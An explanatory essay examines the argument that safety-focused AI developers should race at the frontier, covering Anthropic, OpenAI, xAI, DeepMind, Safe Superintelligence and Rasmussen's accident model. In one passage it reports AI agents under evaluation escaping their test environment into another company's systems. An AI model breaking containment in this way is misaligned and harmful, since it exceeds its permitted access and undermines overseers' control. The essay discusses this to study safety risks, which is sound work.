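# Racing as a safety strategy: the case for careful AI developers staying at the frontier

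## What does it mean to call racing a safety measure?

The racing argument is that an artificial intelligence (AI) company which puts safety first lowers the total risk from AI by competing to build the most capable systems. Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, justifies its existence with this argument. Its shortest statement of the argument is in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document about the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic describes its position there as a "calculated bet". It reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who put safety first should be at the frontier and not "cede that ground" to developers who care less about safety.

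### The frontier and the pressure to move it

An AI model is a program that a company trains by using software to adjust billions of internal numbers until the program does well on enormous amounts of data. More computing power yields a more capable model, predictably enough that companies can plan around it. By the mid-2010s, the computation used to train the largest models was growing tenfold a year, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

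The frontier is the capability level of the most capable AI models at a given time, released or not, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near it. Counting unreleased models can change where the frontier is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that his company first had its Mythos-class models in February and did not make them generally available until June. (The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz printed the whole reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.) If Amodei is right that these models were months ahead of the competition, then for much of the spring the frontier was ahead of any model an ordinary customer could buy.

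A lead is the time a developer is ahead of its nearest rival, and leads in this industry are short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relayed a November 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run "very substantial", which is reasonable given how short those gaps are.

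Developers hurry because old models stop earning. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported, from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, that more than 80 percent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If it released nothing for half a year, it would depend on models of an age that now brings in less than a fifth of its revenue, though some customers would no doubt stay with an old model for want of a new one. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes whether or not its models sell. Developers also hurry because AI now helps to build AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to automate AI research, with a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

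Haste is ordinarily considered a danger. A developer with six weeks rather than six months between finishing a model and selling it does less to test for harmful abilities, find the causes of strange behaviour and repair the problems it finds, and it begins the next model before it has understood the last. Amodei admitted in September 2026 that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported. The same month, Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no developer has solved alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Anthropic itself had written in 2023 that competitive races could lead companies or nations to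 deploy untrustworthy systems. Similarly, in Jens Rasmussen's model of industrial accidents, competitive pressure moves an organization's practice toward the limit of safe work.

Defenders of the racing argument accept most of this, but they argue that a careful company's absence from the race would be even more dangerous. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* calls this position a paradox, because Anthropic says it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, while more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously. The paradox can be resolved, but only by an argument with several separate steps.

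### The argument in steps

1. Powerful AI is coming, whoever builds it.
2. Developers differ in how much care they take.
3. A careful developer at the frontier gains safety research, influence over its rivals, and the power to pre-empt worse actors.
4. These gains exceed the harm the developer does by making AI progress go faster.
5. So a careful developer should compete.

The inevitability claim is the one defenders argue for least. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 review of an earlier Amodei essay, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei rules out most stronger measures by "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless". The evidence for the claim that developers differ in care is mostly about conduct. Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs*, a 2025 profile, reported that Anthropic keeps testing its products for safety when competitors are about to ship theirs.

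The three gains work in different ways. Research benefits because a frontier company has access to the most capable models. The Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told Vox in 2023 that safety research is "very, very bottlenecked" by the need to run experiments on frontier models, and the company reasons that some dangers will appear only in very capable systems, so nobody can study them on small ones. Influence means that rivals copy the careful company's practices, because customers and recruits reward them or because the careful company has shown that they are commercially viable. Pre-emption means that a careful company holds a place at the front that a less careful one might otherwise take. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it wrote, in a passage that appears in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*, that if one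 developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

Weighing the gains against the harm requires two more terms. Acceleration is how much sooner a capability arrives because a particular developer exists. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the developer had not taken part. Suppose a man drives a friend home from a party with great care. Whether he makes the friend safer depends on how the friend would otherwise have travelled. The lift reduces the friend's risk if the alternative was a drunk driver, but increases it a little if the alternative was the train.

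An AI company's carefulness cannot by itself settle whether its racing is a safety measure, because the comparison is between a world with the company and a world without it. Amodei (2026) accepts this standard in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that Anthropic was founded on the idea that it could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist.

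Some invented numbers illustrate the calculation. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without the company is 10 percent. Its presence brings powerful AI a year sooner, which adds 2 percentage points. Its research subtracts 1 point, its influence on rivals another 1, and pre-emption half a point. The total is 9.5 percent, so the company was right to compete. Without the influence on rivals, the total would be 10.5 percent, and the company would have made the world more dangerous even though its own conduct was the same. The answer depends on small differences between large and uncertain quantities, so confidence in either direction is hard to justify.

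### Taking part, keeping level, leading

People on both sides of this debate conflate three claims of different strength. The weakest is that a careful developer should train large models at all. A stronger claim is that it should keep level with the leaders, and the strongest is that it should lead.

If one accepts the point about research, the case for taking part in AI development follows fairly directly. In 2023 Anthropic described a trade-off. It had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also could not be so cautious that careful researchers had to work only with systems "far behind the frontier". A company could meet both requirements while staying a year, or perhaps nine months, behind the frontier. Anthropic did something like this at the start. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only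 when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anyone arguing that a careful developer must keep level also has to show that the gains decay within months. Perhaps they do, since last year's model may not exhibit this year's dangers, and rivals may ignore a company whose products nobody wants. The commercial figures are relevant too, because a developer that depends on sales to pay for its next model cannot freely choose how far behind the frontier to stay. Kaplan made a similar point when he explained the policy change of February 2026 to TIME, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

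Leading is the hardest to support. Its slogan is "you can't do safety from second place", a comment that Nathan Calvin, a critic who scrutinizes AI companies, attributed to Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Amodei's reply to Calvin was more guarded. He wrote that the forces that raise rivals' standards are "hugely more effective" when the company relying on them is at the frontier, which doesn't require being first. By Mowshowitz's summary, he also granted that Anthropic could have handled the second-place comment better. A month later he added in a footnote that the method still works for a company that is not in the lead, but less powerfully. On Amodei's own account, then, the slogan is false as stated, and the claim that remains is that leading helps more. The strength of that claim depends on how much more it helps and on the drawbacks, since Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds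 up the whole field.

The claim about leading has another defect that the weaker claims lack. Several careful companies can take part or keep level at the same time, but only one can lead. If two developers each believe that safety depends on their being first, each has a safety reason to overtake the other, and both will go faster the more sincerely they believe this.

"Race to the top" is Anthropic's name for its strategy of inducing rivals to adopt safer practices by example and market pressure. In the November essay, Amodei insists that it does not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He illustrates the strategy with hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more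 interested in the practice.

The distinction is real because the two strategies succeed under different conditions. A rush to build safe AI first works only if arriving first stops or contains the others, and their own safety work hardly matters. In a race to the top, the entire benefit comes from what the others do about safety, and the company gains nothing by knocking them out. But the distinction covers only the influence part of the argument. Pre-emption still depends on who gets there first, and the same essay contains the sentence "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is running two races at once, one toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and one toward better practice, and that it draws its rivals into both. That seems a fair description of what Amodei wrote.

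### How the argument could be false

Each premise can fail while the others stand, and the failures do different amounts of damage.

The premise that powerful AI is coming may be right about whether it will arrive but wrong about when. If a company's entry brings it forward by several years, it is little comfort that it would have arrived eventually. The premise may also be true only because people believe it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* summarizes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the capability gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. For some values both players race and the premise holds, while for others both pause. In a third region, called Trust, both would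 prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. Powerful AI may well arrive in that case too, but only because neither player is assured that the other will pause, and a developer that tells everyone the race is unstoppable probably makes that assurance harder to get. Defenders of the racing argument worry most about a fourth region, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

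The one natural experiment on record does not settle which of these worlds we are in. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts that Amodei withheld Claude in the summer of 2022 partly to avoid triggering a race, but a race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. This is decent evidence that a startup of about fifty people could not hold back the field by itself, but not evidence about what several large developers could do together.

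The premise that some developers are more careful than others fails if competition removes the differences between them. Anthropic acknowledged this pressure when it told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. The differences might also be too small. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with real sacrifices but still calls its "top" woefully inadequate. If he is right, a win for the most careful company is a smaller improvement than it looks.

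The research benefit would disappear if smaller models, or outside access to other companies' models, served nearly as well. Influence could even do harm. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who holds that Anthropic's building of AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". On that view, the careful company lends respectability to AI development as a whole. Pre-emption fails if the less careful developer reaches the same capability a few months later, which is quite likely given the usual size of leads. And the more careful a company makes its rivals, the less it matters which of them comes first, so nobody can count both influence and pre-emption at full value.

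Even if AI is coming, the company really is more careful, and the research and the influence are both real, its entry can still do net harm if the harm from acceleration outweighs the gains. If the gains are larger, that shows only that competing is better than staying out. A company already in the race has other choices, such as running a few months behind, or keeping level while holding back its newest models. The argument as it stands doesn't show that full speed is better than any of these.

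## Which developers have argued this way, and how do their versions differ?

The racing argument is older than Anthropic. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". By December the two men and several researchers had founded OpenAI. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with the rest of the founders' correspondence.

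### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In his May email, Altman already claimed that AI was inevitable and hoped to pre-empt a worse developer. He didn't claim that his own group would take more care until his June email, when he wrote that safety "should be a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. He didn't consider in either email whether a second laboratory would make the first one hurry.

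The founders worried mainly about who would control AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Musk's 2026 testimony that Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015, and that "there was no counterbalance". He said Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for putting human survival above that of AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

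This fear differs from the fear of a careless developer and has a different remedy. A second laboratory counterbalances Google even if it is no more careful, but it helps prevent accidents only if it is more careful, and it may make them more likely by adding a competitor.

Before OpenAI's launch, Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman to announce $1 billion of funding, not $100 million, so as not to sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to his researchers, and the next day OpenAI raised the salary of everyone on the founding team by $100,000. These moves show how quickly a laboratory founded as a counterweight started to behave as a competitor, although bidding up salaries isn't the same as bringing powerful AI forward.

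In 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, raised the same fear about Musk. They wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid a dictatorship built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. In a passage that readers of *OpenAI Email Archives* singled out, they accepted his worry that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create such a dictatorship, but thought it a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning that he might end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They had noticed that an argument for "someone other than Google" gave no reason to trust whoever that turned out to be.

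### The promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains both the argument for racing and an unusual limit on it. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. But OpenAI also expresses concern about a late race toward AGI that leaves no time for precautions. It therefore promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

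If several careful developers each wanted to lead but all made the promise in OpenAI's Charter, the ones behind would join the one in front, which could then slow down without losing its lead to them. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how likely it is to succeed, and the Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". This weakens the promise, because a company that considers itself the most careful will rarely decide that a rival qualifies.

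The circumstances of 2026 are fairly close to those the clause describes. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI keeps improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer", the likely result is what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Someone who believed this and his claim about Anthropic's lead that spring, and who considered the company safety-conscious, could reasonably conclude that the clause's condition had been met. OpenAI does not have to accept any of these premises, and it has continued to compete.

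It is unclear whether the promise still stands, because OpenAI has neither withdrawn it nor shown any sign of relying on it. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the Charter with the principles that Altman published in April 2026 and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, since the new document has no such promise. That goes a little too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June with the clause intact. But in a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work.

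Altman (2026) comes closest to replacing the 2018 Charter clause in *Our principles*, where he expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI developers to make sure that serious safety problems are solved before OpenAI goes further. This is broader than the clause in one respect, since it doesn't require a worthy rival to be ahead. But it depends on others agreeing to take part, while OpenAI could have kept the Charter promise by itself.

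Altman's new principles also change the danger and the remedy. In 2015 the founders wanted a counterbalance to a dominant company. Altman now contrasts a world in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which people everywhere have access to it. The Decoder pointed out that he omits a third possibility, many competing providers, and that this lets OpenAI present itself as a force for decentralization while remaining a central supplier. Gioino (2026) adds in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. The deletion is weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct, but it is consistent with the other changes.

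### The argument from unused computing power

OpenAI has also made an argument for speed that would hold even if it had no rivals. Its February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* favours a gradual transition because that gives people and institutions time to adapt. In the post, Sam Altman judged that the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff, meaning a slow climb from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He thought an early AGI made a slow takeoff more likely, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning less unused computing power that developers could put towards a more capable AI.

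Altman made this argument in a sentence or two. Hadshar and Lintz developed it fully in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, making the case as charitably as they could, though they were not fully convinced by it.

They begin by claiming that gradual progress is safer than sudden progress because regulators can respond to each new ability, and researchers can use one generation of models to help make the next one safe. A sudden jump could produce AI that existing safety methods can't handle.

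The next claim is that developers keep jumps in AI ability small by using new chips as they arrive. Manufacturers go on making more and better chips whether or not anyone trains larger models. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the computing power available for AI doubles every year. A developer that uses all of it doubles the size of its training runs each year. If every developer stops for four years, the first training run afterwards can be sixteen times as large as the last one before the pause, and abilities that would have come in four steps come in one.

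Moving fast brings AGI sooner, so Hadshar and Lintz need a further premise, that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Their reason is that safety researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, and governments can see what they are regulating. One commenter on their post guessed that a pause gains about six months now and loses about three later. If so, moving fast is better only if a late month is worth more than two early ones. Another commenter put the value of late time for alignment research at ten times that of early time. The whole argument depends on this ratio, and both commenters' numbers are guesses.

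Even then, the time gained has to be enough. Hadshar and Lintz admit that they understand this part least, because it depends on how hard alignment is. They also assume that coordination is easier now than it will be later, because there are only a few leading developers, all of them Western at the time of writing. That assumption is weaker now if Chinese developers are as close behind as Amodei believes.

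Under this argument, acceleration is a benefit rather than a drawback, at least while spare chips remain. A company that accepts this has much less reason to hold back than one that only thinks it must keep up with its rivals.

OpenAI has also tried to increase the supply of chips, which is an obvious objection to this argument. A year after the post, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with investors, including the United Arab Emirates, to raise as much as $7 trillion for chip manufacturing. The sum was implausibly large, but if the danger is a large stock of computing power waiting for a more capable AI, making chips cheaper and more plentiful adds to that danger and also brings AGI sooner. In 2026 Altman was still defending the purchase of "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", and he wanted new technology to lower the cost of AI infrastructure.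 He justified both on the grounds of universal prosperity rather than safety.

A decent but limited reply is that chips that developers put to work on the day they arrive are not an overhang. A chip that serves chatbot customers today can run copies of a much better system tomorrow, so a world with many busy chips could still see a sudden jump in AI capabilities if somebody discovers a better method. The reply also gives no reason to want more chips. The argument from unused computing power may justify using existing chips, but it can't justify campaigning to build more, and OpenAI has done both.

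The overhang argument also doesn't apply to every kind of pause. If governments limited chip production along with training, little unused computing power would accumulate. Hadshar and Lintz list among their main uncertainties whether anyone can slow AI without creating an overhang, and they note that a small overhang might not lead to a slow takeoff if the race intensifies.

### xAI, Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence

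Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, according to Fortune (2023), and in July he announced his own AI company, xAI. His explanation, CMSWire reported, was that AGI was going to happen and that one could be either a spectator or a participant. A spectator "can't do much to influence the outcome", while a participant could create an alternative "hopefully better" than Google DeepMind or the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership. The Tribune reported that he wanted a "good AGI" and had accused OpenAI and Google of ignoring the risks to humans.

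Musk's argument is Altman's 2015 argument with OpenAI added to the list of companies to fear. Signing the letter and founding the company are not strictly inconsistent, since someone can want everyone to stop but prefer to take part if they don't. But each new developer is another party that a pause would have to include. Musk's choice between spectator and participant also leaves out people who influence AI through law or public pressure, as the letter's signatories were trying to do.

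Musk's safeguard was to train xAI's models to be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking", which does not commit the company to any limit on its speed. He added that xAI was not publicly traded and so was free of some market pressure. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) reported that the judge in the 2026 trial found it "ironic" that he was building a company in the same field despite the risks. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's side went further and argued that Musk had been content with a for-profit OpenAI while he thought he could control it. Neither side in a lawsuit is a neutral judge of the other's motives, but someone who wanted only to be in charge would have made the same argument as Musk.

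Other developers entered the race to balance Google DeepMind, so it has to justify only staying in front, not joining late. The evidence for its view is secondhand. In September 2026, Outlook India described a company that was studying how AI might improve itself, building controls for AI agents, and having evaluators test systems without knowing who had made them. Google's leaders, meanwhile, stressed acceleration and a place at the frontier, and did not endorse Amodei's call for a slower pace. On this account, safety work accompanies the race but does not limit its speed, and there is no particular rival whose victory would be worse.

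Safe Superintelligence tried to separate building powerful AI from selling it. Sutskever co-founded it in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, and the founding announcement promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, with no commercial releases along the way. The founders feared commercial pressure more than any one rival, but they still planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible, provided that safety stayed ahead. With no products, the company had little market influence over other developers' practices. In November 2025, Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he might change the plan, partly because he saw value in letting the public experience powerful AI gradually, which is close to OpenAI's reasoning in 2023.

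### Democracies and authoritarian states

In the geopolitical version, the feared rival is an authoritarian government rather than a careless company. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 post that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could cause grievous harm, as could a misaligned AI. Amodei developed the point in June 2026. He compared a country facing a rival three years ahead of it in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, and he fears that powerful AI could make repression permanent. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment, denies both to adversaries, and coordinates on defence and safety rules. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Ideally, he writes, the whole world would eventually join.

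The corporate version is mostly about accidents and bad habits, which more careful work can reduce. The geopolitical version is about how people intend to use AI, and a dictator would be more dangerous with an AI that obeyed its makers perfectly. It also gives no reason to prefer careful companies, since a careless American developer would keep the United States ahead just as well. Several American developers are so close together that the departure of any one would hardly change the national lead. A company that cites China to justify its own place at the frontier therefore needs a further argument for why it in particular should be there.

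Governments can also slow their rivals in ways that companies cannot. Anthropic cannot stop OpenAI from buying chips, but the United States can restrict sales to China, and Amodei credits these export controls with much of the American lead. A country can thus stay ahead without its own developers hurrying. If that works, the geopolitical argument supports caution at home at least as well as it supports speed. But the actual gap is much smaller than the three years in Amodei's comparison. Denying chips to a government also makes it awkward to then ask that government to slow down, as Amodei proposed three months later.

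For the national version, Amodei proposes a legal restraint. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models, and the government could block those that present unacceptable risks.

| Developer or group | Feared rival | Claimed benefit | Promised restraint | Used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Google at first; now a few companies in control of superintelligence | A counterbalance, gradual progress, wide access | Stop competing with a careful project close to AGI and assist it | No sign of it |
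| xAI | Google DeepMind, and OpenAI with Microsoft | A "good AGI" | No limit on speed in Musk's launch argument | Nothing to use |
| Google DeepMind | None named | Safety controls built alongside more capable AI | None on pace | Nothing to use |
| Safe Superintelligence | Commercial pressure, not a particular rival | Safety work free of product deadlines | No products before superintelligence | Yes, as of late 2025, though under review |
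| Coalition of democracies (Amodei's proposal) | Authoritarian states | Protection from conquest and repression | Mandatory tests and a government power to block models | Still a proposal |

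## How does the argument change a model of industrial accidents?

Few of the restraints that AI developers have promised have yet been tested by a deadline. Many in older industries have, and Jens Rasmussen spent several decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory studying why they failed. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he attributed major accidents to a "systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" under competitive pressure to cut costs, rather than to unlucky combinations of separate mistakes. He cited court reports on the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough, the Chernobyl reactor and the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, and saw this pattern in all of them. Chernobyl is an odd example of competition, since it was a state plant in the Soviet Union. The racing argument complicates Rasmussen's model because it recommends, as a safety measure,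 some of the hurry that he blamed for accidents.

### How ordinary work moves toward an accident

Rasmussen treated safety as a job that people at several levels share. Governments pass laws, regulators and industry associations turn the laws into rules, companies turn the rules into policies, managers turn the policies into plans, and staff carry out the plans on a hazardous process. Reports of what happened should go back up through logs, incident reports and safety reviews. But the levels change at different speeds, with technology the fastest and law the slowest. Rasmussen wrote that regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules. AI models go out of date so quickly that a dozen generations could pass in that time.

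Rasmussen modelled work inside a company as a space with three edges. Beyond the first, the company fails economically; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, the boundary of acceptable performance, work is no longer safe. Managers push for cheaper, faster work to avoid economic failure, a pressure Rasmussen called the cost gradient. Staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which creates an effort gradient. Both gradients lead toward the boundary of acceptable performance because people are moving away from the other two edges.

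People can reach the boundary without aiming for it. Instructions never cover every circumstance, so people vary their methods from day to day. Rasmussen points out that civil servants can go on strike just by following all their rules. He compares these small variations in method to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. On their own, the variations would roughly cancel out, but people tend to keep changes that save money or effort and drop those that don't, so the average practice moves in one direction.

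His worked example is the Zeebrugge ferry. A shipyard had added heavy equipment to the ship, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and passenger managers let too many people aboard. Operations managers, short of time, transferred the ship to a port with a different berth. This changed the docking procedure, and the crew developed unsafe habits. All these people were trying to run their own part of the business efficiently. Together they produced an unstable ship and a dangerous way of docking it, and none of them could see both problems.

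They could not see the boundary partly because engineers protect hazardous systems with several independent defences. If someone neglects one defence, nothing happens, because the others still work, so that person assumes it wasn't needed. But whether it was safe to neglect depends on what other people, perhaps in other companies, have done to the remaining defences. Rasmussen concluded that under steady cost pressure such defences are likely to decay together, until a normal variation in somebody's behaviour triggers an accident. Preventing that variation would only have delayed the accident until some other variation triggered it.

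Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, applied the model to hospitals and added a line that the organization draws for itself inside the true boundary. Only an accident shows for certain where the true boundary is. When staff notice that they have crossed their own line, they call this a near miss and quickly move back inside it. Most crossings do no harm, so people come to think the line was too strict, and it gradually moves outward. A painful, well-publicized accident usually moves it back in a single step.

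Managers can push back with a safety campaign. Rasmussen called the effect of such a campaign a counter-gradient, and he thought it worked only while somebody kept pushing. Cook and Rasmussen add that a counter-gradient is hard to sustain while everything appears to be going well. Protective equipment doesn't reliably help either, because people adapt to it. Studies of anti-lock brakes and of separate bicycle paths found that changes in people's behaviour offset the improvement. Rasmussen thought the most promising remedy was to find the boundary, make it visible, and let people practise working near it.

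### The same map for an AI company

A frontier developer reaches the edge of economic failure when it can no longer pay for its next model. Anthropic's huge fixed bill for chips and servers brings that edge closer and makes the cost gradient steeper. Competition also steepens the gradient. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes developers who respond to a competitor's breakthrough by quickly releasing their own models, often cutting short the safety evaluations they had planned. One anonymous participant in a survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expected firms to release models even when they understood internally that outsized harms were probable. These are informed opinions, and nobody has measured how steep the gradient is.

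The pressure may be greatest on companies that are behind, if the finding in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) holds in real races. That would give a careful company a decent reason to stay in front, where it would find it easier to remain careful. But if the careful company leads, the company under the most pressure will be one of the less careful ones.

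The effort gradient is easier to overlook. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. An engineer approving a thousand lines written by a model can read them closely, skim them, or ask another model to check them, and the last two take much less time. Any single decision to skim is probably harmless, but it becomes dangerous if everyone skims in the same month, each relying on somebody else to have read the important part.

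The counter-gradient consists of the people and rules that make a developer slow down: safety researchers, tests before release, published policies, staff who object, and outside assessors where they have access. For example, Anthropic postponed its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reported Amodei's statement that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. If so, somebody pushed against the gradient without an accident to strengthen their case, which Cook and Rasmussen's work suggests is rare.

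Deciding what would count as crossing the boundary is harder. Rasmussen was concerned with crossings that people cannot undo, so for AI, crossing could reasonably mean that a developer loses control of a model, or of the means to copy it, and can't recover in time to prevent serious harm. For example, a developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). A bad answer to one customer is usually less serious.

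Many real events fall between an accident and a near miss. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environment and into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treats this as evidence that escape from containment is no longer hypothetical. One could call it an accident, because the agents broke into another company's systems, or a near miss, because people regained control. An organization that records it as an accident has reason to move its own limit inward, but if it records a near miss, it may conclude that its recovery measures work.

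Developers have not defined in advance how much risk is too much, so they can hardly notice if they are drifting toward that limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that their safety policies typically use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without specifying what would meet or violate the standard. Google DeepMind's policy even allows a comparison with competitors' risks to count in favour of release.

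### What happens when speed counts as protection

Amodei's November essay contains a version of Rasmussen's model. Amodei grants that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and he offers the race to the top as "a powerful way to counteract it". In Rasmussen's terms, competition is the gradient and influence over rivals is the counter-gradient. But if a company has more influence when it leads, as Amodei believes, it needs speed to make full use of that influence. Work that makes the company faster can then count as safety work because it strengthens the counter-gradient, even though the same work belongs to the cost gradient in Rasmussen's model.

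Managers might meet to decide whether to release a model on Tuesday or test it for another two weeks. In an ordinary company, the sales manager wants Tuesday and the safety manager wants the two weeks. They may decide badly, but everyone can see that they are trading sales against safety. In a company that accepts the racing argument, the safety manager also has a reason to want Tuesday, because a less careful rival might release first, win the customers and gain more influence over how the industry behaves. The safety manager may still ask for the two weeks, but the delay now has a safety risk as well as a safety benefit, and the sales manager can argue for Tuesday on safety grounds.

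This can happen even when everyone is sincere. A safety manager will tend to resist a commercial excuse if she sees through it, but she has good reason to consider a safety argument from a trusted colleague. The more the staff care about catastrophe, the more weight they may give to the claim that losing the lead makes it more likely. So the reversal could be strongest in the companies with the most conscientious staff.

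The argument also weakens a standard remedy. Barkett and colleagues want safety teams to report through managers who are insulated from release dates, and to be able to halt a release without being overruled by people under pressure to ship. This advice assumes that a safety team free of commercial managers will resist that pressure. It is sensible for an organization like NASA before the *Challenger* disaster, where managers overruled engineers who wanted to postpone the launch. But a team that believes safety depends on keeping up with competitors may use its independence to recommend keeping up. The team would also have to be free of that belief, or at least include a member whose job is to dispute it.

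The racing argument also adds a boundary to the model. For a company that accepts the argument, falling too far behind is a safety failure as well as a commercial one, and moving away from this boundary brings the company closer to the boundary of acceptable performance, and vice versa. The new boundary lies close to that of economic failure, since a developer with outdated models loses both customers and influence. It is also fairly easy to see, because rivals announce their models and publish test scores, so a company can check every week how far behind it is. By contrast, the company may learn where the boundary of acceptable performance lies only by crossing it. People who have to steer between two boundaries but can see only one will usually keep a safe distance from the one they can see.

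Speed can still protect people. A fire engine that rushes through town protects the people in the burning house but endangers the people crossing the road. Speed at an AI company might also reduce some risks and increase others. But a fire service can count its crashes and time its journeys, and the same officials can look at both figures before deciding how fast the engines should go.

### A toy calculation

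These numbers are invented and only illustrate how the reversal works. Suppose a company has a safety margin of 10 units. Commercial pressure uses up 2 units a year and safety work restores 1.5, so the margin shrinks by half a unit a year and lasts 20 years.

Now suppose the company redirects a third of its safety effort, worth 0.5 units a year, to keeping up with rivals. Safety work then restores only 1 unit a year, and the redirected effort raises the pressure to 2.5. The margin shrinks by 1.5 units a year and lasts less than 7 years.

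| What happens to the 0.5 units of safety effort | Pressure per year | Restored per year | Net loss per year | Margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It restores margin | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 20 years |
| The company cuts it | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 years |
| The company redirects it to keeping up | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Under 7 years |

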